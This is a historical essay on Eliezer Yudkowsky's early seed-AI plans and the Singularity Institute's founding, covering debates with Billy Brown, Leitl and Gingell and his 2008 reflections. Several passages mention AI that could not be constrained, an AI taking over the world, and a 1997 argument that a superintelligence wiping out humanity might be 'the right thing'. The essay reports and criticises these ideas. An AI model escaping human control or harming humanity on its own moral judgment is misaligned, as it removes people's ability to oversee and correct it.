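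The *Plan* had called the organisation simply the Singularity Institute. With enough money, its work would have been more varied, and might have included studying cognitive science or designing space stations where some people could survive a nanotechnological war. The founders added artificial intelligence to the name and, according to Timelines Wiki, gave the organisation's main purpose on its tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

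The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status. In an announcement preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told readers that donations from Americans were now tax-deductible. At the time, the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects. Donations would support its long-term purpose, which was to design, develop and teach the one seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI.

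Yudkowsky worried that donors and directors would change the project's goal. In the *Plan* he described a nightmare in which the engineers are almost ready to run a working seed AI, but the board is made up of funders who thought the Singularity sounded exciting and never really got used to the idea. They lose their nerve, or demand something like Asimov's laws. He also feared that a board might stop all AI research long before then and concentrate on uploading.

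Yudkowsky wanted to prevent this by limiting everybody's power, including his own, and keeping power "distributed over all the Singularitarians in the effort". He wrote that the great questions about the Singularity were "ultimately, engineering questions", and that neither a board nor a vote should decide them. The Institute would publish its accounts and, if he got his way, its salaries. Its staff could resign together, take the open-source code and start another institute.

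Max More could have approved of much of this, since it protects people from central control by letting them leave. But Yudkowsky applied the principle only to the organisation, not to the AI it was building. His engineers would be free to overrule the board in order to finish the AI, which nobody would then be able to control. When the Institute dropped open-source development, it also removed the engineers' simplest way to leave with the code.

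According to Timelines Wiki, the Institute kept its founders' stated purpose until 2006 and changed it in 2007. By 2011 the Singularity Institute gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, which doesn't require it to build anything. The Institute formally launched Flare, its language project, in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003.

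### Brown's tool

Yudkowsky had already heard a proposal for a different AI project before he wrote the *Plan*. On 7 December 1998, Billy Brown asked on the Extropians list why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could constrain one for long, but to Brown (1998) this was a good reason to build something else. He would keep Yudkowsky's general approach and make three changes:

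- The AI would start with a single top-level goal and stop running when it had achieved it.
- It would have no module for thinking about its own thoughts.
- It could write and modify other programs, but couldn't change its own code while it was running.

Brown expected the result to be a very powerful tool that wasn't sentient. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but programmers could build it much sooner and use it to write better AIs. He hoped it would help researchers enhance human beings in time to prevent an AI from taking over the world.

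Yudkowsky replied three hours later that the main reason to build a seed AI was to beat the nanotechnologists. He argued that Brown had removed features that any useful AI would need. If one module can think about a second, and the second can think about the first, he said, the AI is arguably already thinking about itself. Eurisko had to monitor its own rules to learn which ones worked, and Yudkowsky thought it would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't. He also asked how an AI that didn't understand itself could explain its proposed changes to the people who had to implement them.

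He also thought that somebody would eventually build the full version, especially if the code of a crippled one was in circulation, and he doubted that such tools would do much for human enhancement. Some of these are serious objections to Brown's design, but none is a reason why a project needs a seed AI as its goal.

The next day Brown (1998) proposed that people take care over the order in which they built the parts of a sentient AI, not that they never build one. They could begin with a limited program that writes code, a little like the "wizards" that guide users through tasks in Microsoft Access. After a few more steps they would have a programming module, which he thought would be the most powerful programmer's tool ever written. They could sell it to pay for research. For each later improvement, people would decide what they wanted, ask the AI to write it and add the code themselves.

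Brown accepted that this couldn't last, because somebody would eventually make a sentient version by accident. He thought that everyone with a copy would probably have some of the advantages of AI for a decade or so first. With luck, people might also connect parts of the program to their own minds through neural interfaces. He hoped for this so that "our fate doesn't end up in the hands of one individual".

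This was a practical project aimed at a distributed future, with a small first product, likely customers and a way to pay for the next stage. A year later, the early stages of Yudkowsky's plan looked rather similar. He too wanted to start with AI that helped programmers, and he didn't give Chrystalyn the power to alter its own design. Chrystalyn would still have watched and improved its own rules, as Eurisko did, so he hadn't conceded everything to Brown. There is also no evidence that he got the idea from Brown. But he now agreed that programmers could leave out a good deal of a seed AI and still have something useful.

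By June 1999, Brown's own plans also led to a seed AI. He told Yudkowsky that he would take the "evil capitalistic software tycoon" route in case the open-source one failed. His company would invest in better programming tools, starting with about a thousand lines of code and working up to about ten million. By then, Brown thought, the software would do most of what Elisson needed, and building a seed AI should be feasible. He didn't say what had become of his plan to put the tools into people's heads. The company could have sold the same tools without going on to build a seed AI, as he had suggested in December, or at least put off building one for a decade.

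## The appeal of a problem that could be solved by design

A good future made of markets, uploads and enhanced people depended on millions of strangers deciding well, and nobody was in a position to say whether they would. Perhaps seed AI won supporters because it made the outcome depend instead on a few programmers designing one machine correctly, a problem that a gifted programmer could work on.

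Some people may have turned to seed AI because they looked at the evidence and judged that building an AI was the part of the problem they could solve. Others may have enjoyed programming and disliked politics, and so preferred a future in which programming was what mattered. Both groups would join the same project and might give the same reasons for it. But if a more tractable route appeared, the first group would switch to it, while the second would find a reason to keep working on AI.

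Skill makes it harder to tell a reason to work on something from a reason to expect it to succeed. A good programmer who wants to help has a sensible reason to work on software, but being good at programming is no reason to expect that programming will be enough to create a mind.

### Politics as engineering

The "Don't meddle" rule, which steered Singularitarians away from politics, wasn't absolute. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky listed "meddling" among the things the Institute could do with $100 million to $1 billion, and gave independent patent agencies and government hearings on biotechnology as examples. So he objected to meddling partly because of its cost. A group with two developers probably gets more from writing software than from lobbying, and he could have reached that conclusion without any dislike of politics.

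His plans for dealing with patents look more like a matter of taste. A US patent lasted twenty years, so if a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the patent would outlast his deadline for nanotechnological war. He proposed a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore would let open-source projects use the resulting inventions, patented or not. If that failed in court, he would rely on the software's modular design. The installer would fetch the forbidden modules from servers in China or Russia, where anonymous programmers would have written them. He admitted that a judge might be sceptical and that users might still be liable. The plan is ingenious, and it would not require the project to persuade a legislature.

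He treated the AI's goals in a similar way. He wrote that there were deep policy questions about how to program the final AI, asked who should decide them, and answered, "Well, me, of course." More seriously, he said the decision should go to whoever knew the most about the seed AI, since that person would also decide whether to add any other feature. If a vote among Singularitarians could settle the matter, he asked, why not the board, or the government? He also gave a personal reason. In his experience, power was something other people used to "screw up your life", and he wondered whether this came from his "pseudotraumatic childhood".

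Understanding a program helps an engineer predict what it will do, but doesn't qualify them to say what it should do. This hardly mattered to Yudkowsky as long as he expected a superintelligence to find the right goals for itself. But anyone who agreed with Bostrom that the builders' choices might last would see the engineer as making a political decision for everybody.

Yudkowsky expected other programmers to like the project for much the same reasons. He wrote that every true hacker wants to "code an AI and save the world", although he didn't intend to rely on that desire. He advised mentioning both the software's usefulness and saving the world in the project's literature, with more about the software, but never ranking their importance, because people could decide that for themselves. He was evidently planning for volunteers who came for either reason. But this is a recruiter's guess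 about what attracts people, and hardly any of the recruits recorded what had attracted them.

### Leitl and Gingell ask for evidence

In November 1998 Yudkowsky claimed on the Extropians list that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the price others had estimated, apparently for self-replicating machines. Eugene Leitl asked how he would do it, especially at the low end of about a billion dollars, and asked for a schedule that accounted for "MMM", presumably *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

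Yudkowsky replied on 7 November that he hadn't heard any schedules from the self-replicator people either, or from the people who had said they would remodel the basement in two weeks. His estimate of a billion dollars was "a Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time he thought everything in *Coding a Transhuman AI* would need. He had a list of parts to estimate from, but nobody had built any of them.

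Leitl also objected to the "I" in "I could build". In a project of that size, he wrote, Yudkowsky would be more of a "glorified administrator", and a team, which Leitl called a superorganism, would produce the superintelligence. Sullivan had said much the same about Boeing and Microsoft two months earlier. Yudkowsky told Leitl not to be too sure. He found organisations harder to design than computer architectures, and thought that implementing such a design required a larger and more secure power base. But he needed only enough of an organisation to free himself for other work, and designing that would be far easier than designing a seed AI.

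This remark comes closer than any other he made in 1998 to giving ease of design as a reason. But it is about his own abilities, and a person who knows he is bad at organisations may be right to leave them alone. He went on to call a seed AI "a quick kill". If that wasn't possible, people could create increasingly sophisticated kinds of intelligence enhancement, from collaborative filtering (software that pools many people's opinions to make recommendations) to brain surgery. In this message, then, he would try AI first because it would be quick if it worked, and he had a fallback if it didn't. That sounds like a judgement about evidence. By April 2001, his fallback was only another way of building a seed AI.

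In a message of September 1999, Matt Gingell compared the design to classical AI. He asked Yudkowsky to identify the "cardboard box" that AI research was stuck in, and to say what he would change if he were in charge and had five years. Yudkowsky answered that he thought of "AI" and "transhuman AI" as two entirely different fields. In his view, researchers in the existing field insisted on simplified models and tackled one piece of one problem at a time, when they should be building whole cognitive architectures. He said he appreciated the "humongous complexity" of the human mind and did not imagine that a transhuman AI would be small. He thought the difference was ultimately that he had "faced up to the problem".

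This is strong evidence that he didn't choose AI because he thought it was easy. In the *Plan* he called the creation of any mind "the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence", and he expected it to take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original work. But he gave Gingell no reason to believe the task was solvable. The best evidence available in 1999 was some forty years of disappointing progress in AI, which he avoided counting by placing his own project in a different field. Finney had looked at the same history in 1996 and concluded that AI was a long way off. Recognising that a problem is huge may keep someone from giving up early, but it doesn't make success more likely than one would expect from that history.

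### The price of getting started

On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky gave a reason for preferring AI to enhancement that was unrelated to his own talents. A reader later quoted the message in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008). He said that he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, and would gladly give them all the ideas he had come up with while exploring general strategies for a Singularity, before he specialised in AI. But somebody would have to pay at least $100 million a year just to get started, and resolve the legal problems with the FDA, the American agency that approves drugs and medical devices. "Hence," he wrote, "the Singularity Institute 'for Artificial Intelligence'." He said that humanity wasn't attentive enough to support enhancement, and that Moore's Law was continuing in the meantime.

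In the *Plan* he had wanted $300,000 to keep the project going for three years, so by his own estimates AI was about a thousand times cheaper per year to start than enhancement. This cost difference is the best evidence that he really was judging tractability. It would have applied equally to someone who disliked programming, and he named the conditions under which enhancement would be worth pursuing. Such a judgement also fits his earlier interest in brain enhancement, in 1996.

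The message compares only the costs of starting. By his own estimates, finishing an AI might still cost a billion dollars, so a small group might be able to afford to start one but not to finish it. He also wrote the message four years after his first design, when he was working for an institute with AI in its name. And he compared AI only with enhancement, leaving out Hanson's economy of uploads and Sullivan's firms, which needed no institute because investors and customers would pay for them.

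### What Yudkowsky remembered in 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about his early mistakes, calling his younger selves by names such as "Eliezer1997". He wrote about his motives more directly in these posts than in any of his documents from the 1990s.

Yudkowsky (2008) traced some of this to childhood. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalled that his parents had played down intelligence and praised experience, and that he had decided anyone who did this didn't understand intelligence. From the age of eleven, he expected to work on nanotechnology. When he encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he "knew at once" that he would spend his life creating one. He later considered this a "happy death spiral", in which admiring something makes a person accept more flattering claims about it, which increase the admiration. He came to believe,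 for instance, that the speed of light would surely be no barrier to a superintelligence.

A love of intelligence explains why he wanted a Singularity, but it could equally have led him to enhancement. As a teenager he hoped to find a way to make people more intelligent, even if it took his whole life. In his 1996 list posts he still described a Singularity that the computer industry would bring about. He may therefore have known at once what he wanted, before he knew that he would try to build it himself.

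Yudkowsky also described a strong faith in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he wrote that he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technological progress, when he was nine. He grew up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side in a long struggle, and regulators and solemn committees as opponents or obstacles. This fits the distrust of boards and votes in the *Plan*, but many extropians felt the same. In September 2000, *The Extropian Creed* described them as wanting to push ahead with every kind of technology while getting rid of governments. More and Hanson also had little faith in central planners, and neither turned to seed AI.

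In the same post he wrote that he became alarmed about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether defence against it would be easy. Other people talked about impregnable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon. He then decided to hurry AI so that it would come before nanotechnology. He wrote that he had been planning to hurry AI anyway, "but now, with a different reason". If he remembered this correctly, the deadline didn't cause his choice, and his attachment to AI seems to have been older than one of his main arguments for it.

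The clearest account of how design could take the place of an answer is in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which he posted on 19 September 2008. There Yudkowsky reconstructed an argument from 1997 that creating a superintelligence must be right. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and V the value of an action if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so

expected value of an action = p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V

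Every action's value is multiplied by the same p, so p doesn't affect which action is best, and a person can act as if life certainly has a meaning. Since humans were still arguing about what that meaning was, he concluded that the question was probably too hard for them and they needed a superintelligence to answer it. If someone objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do.

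The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that building a superintelligence is the action with the highest V. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2008 that this conclusion also required assuming that a mind clever enough to discover what is right would necessarily do it. On that assumption, a programmer only needed to know how to build intelligence and could leave moral questions to the machine. Yudkowsky also remembered hoping that the machine would explain consciousness and why anything exists. The goal systems he designed in 1996 and 1998 support this recollection. But the argument applies to any mind that is intelligent enough, which might have included an upload or an enhanced human.

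Yudkowsky blamed his mistake on low standards rather than on wanting AI. He wrote that a liking for intelligence and "any amount of technophilia and science fiction" couldn't have misled him if he had held himself to a higher standard. He had asked whether he was allowed to hold the beliefs he liked, and whether he was forced to hold the ones he disliked. He also thought he had used the phrase "best guess" as an excuse. His reply to Leitl seems a fair example, though he didn't mention it.

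In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he recalled that he had mostly dismissed academic AI as "a sick, dead field", which matches what he told Gingell. He blamed this on having read too few AI books, and the wrong ones. But he expected intelligence to be a large puzzle with many pieces, so he also read neuroanatomy, cognitive psychology and evolutionary biology, and didn't rush to implement the first idea that seemed to work. This suggests he wasn't simply a programmer in love with his own ideas, since someone who only wanted to write code would probably have started sooner.

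In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described realising in late 2002 that he had to stop and say he didn't yet know how to build an AI safely. He had put this off partly because AI researchers admire people who say they are ready to write code, and he had absorbed the same attitude. He complained that the field had no place for someone who intended to build a general AI but was still working out what he needed to know. Ben Goertzel replied in the comments that people call this "theoretical AI research" and that many academics do it. Yudkowsky's account is useful evidence that concern for status made him slow to change course, but it tells us little about why he began working on seed AI, which he had been doing for at least four years by 2002.

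These recollections may be inaccurate. In *The Sheer Folly* Yudkowsky wrote that memory is fallible and that he didn't trust his own reconstruction. He asked readers not to make him read his old writings because it was too painful, so he probably didn't check the details. For example, he refers to AI proposals of 1997, but the earliest surviving design is from September 1998. Earlier drafts may have existed, or the year may be approximate. He was also writing lessons in how to reason, which gave him a motive to choose instructive mistakes and to exaggerate how foolish he had been.

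In 2008 he still wanted to build an AI, so the mistakes he examined were haste, vagueness and a false belief about morality. He had no particular reason to ask why he had gone from expecting many minds to planning for one, and he didn't discuss it.

### Later accounts by outsiders

Journalists and historians of the movement have been more interested in what came out of the Extropians list than in this change of mind. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, begins with "a teenage supergenius" joining a mailing list in the nineties, and follows the consequences to the effective altruism and AI risk movements, some bizarre cults and the birth of Bitcoin. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, adds the rationalist movement and modern AI philosophy to these consequences. Both accounts support the view that one newcomer mattered a great deal, but they trace what came afterwards,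 so they can't explain why he chose a seed AI.

An article in Harper's (2015) comes closer to an explanation. It describes people who hoped open-source code could make banks and governments unnecessary, and a young man who asked how likely such code was to turn into Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. It groups extropians and singularitarians with cypherpunks, who hoped to protect people's freedom with encryption, and says all three had for decades imagined "a world made out of code".

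All of these groups liked technical solutions, so that preference is a poor explanation of why one of them wanted a single AI. A cypherpunk who designs a currency without a central bank is also turning a question about society into one that a few programmers can answer, and the currency is about as distributed as anything on the Extropians list. Hanson's betting markets were also a technical design. The preference can help explain why these people chose code over campaigning, but to choose a single AI they would also have had to believe that one program could become powerful enough to settle everything else.

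### Motives and arguments

People often find a true answer because they wanted it badly enough to keep looking, so a personal motive for choosing seed AI would not count against the case for it. If a diary turned up in which Yudkowsky admitted that he chose seed AI because he loved programming and hated committees, we would learn nothing about whether a mind's improvements get harder faster than the mind gets better. Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies would be exactly as strong as before.

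The same suspicion would apply to everyone else. Hanson, who became an economist, expected a future that economists could analyse, and Burkhead, who was trying to improve himself, decided that the seed was within us. Yudkowsky had already made this joke about everyone, including himself, in his biblical parody.

Motive does matter when someone asks for trust instead of offering an argument, because strong hopes make a person more likely to claim an ability he lacks. Suppose a hopeful person would say "I can build this" 95% of the time if he could and 90% of the time if he couldn't. If you had given him a 1% chance of being able to build it, his claim should raise your estimate only to about 1.1%. If a more cautious person would say it 50% of the time if he could and 1% of the time if he couldn't, the same claim should raise your estimate from 1% to about 34%.

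*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is about a modern form of this problem, how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. In 1998 and 1999 his readers had to decide how much to trust his statement "I, personally, think I can do it" and a billion-dollar estimate that he openly called intuitive. Leitl and Gingell both asked for something they could check. A programmer who joined him without asking for that was relying on Yudkowsky's confidence, and needed to know how much Yudkowsky wanted his claims to be true.
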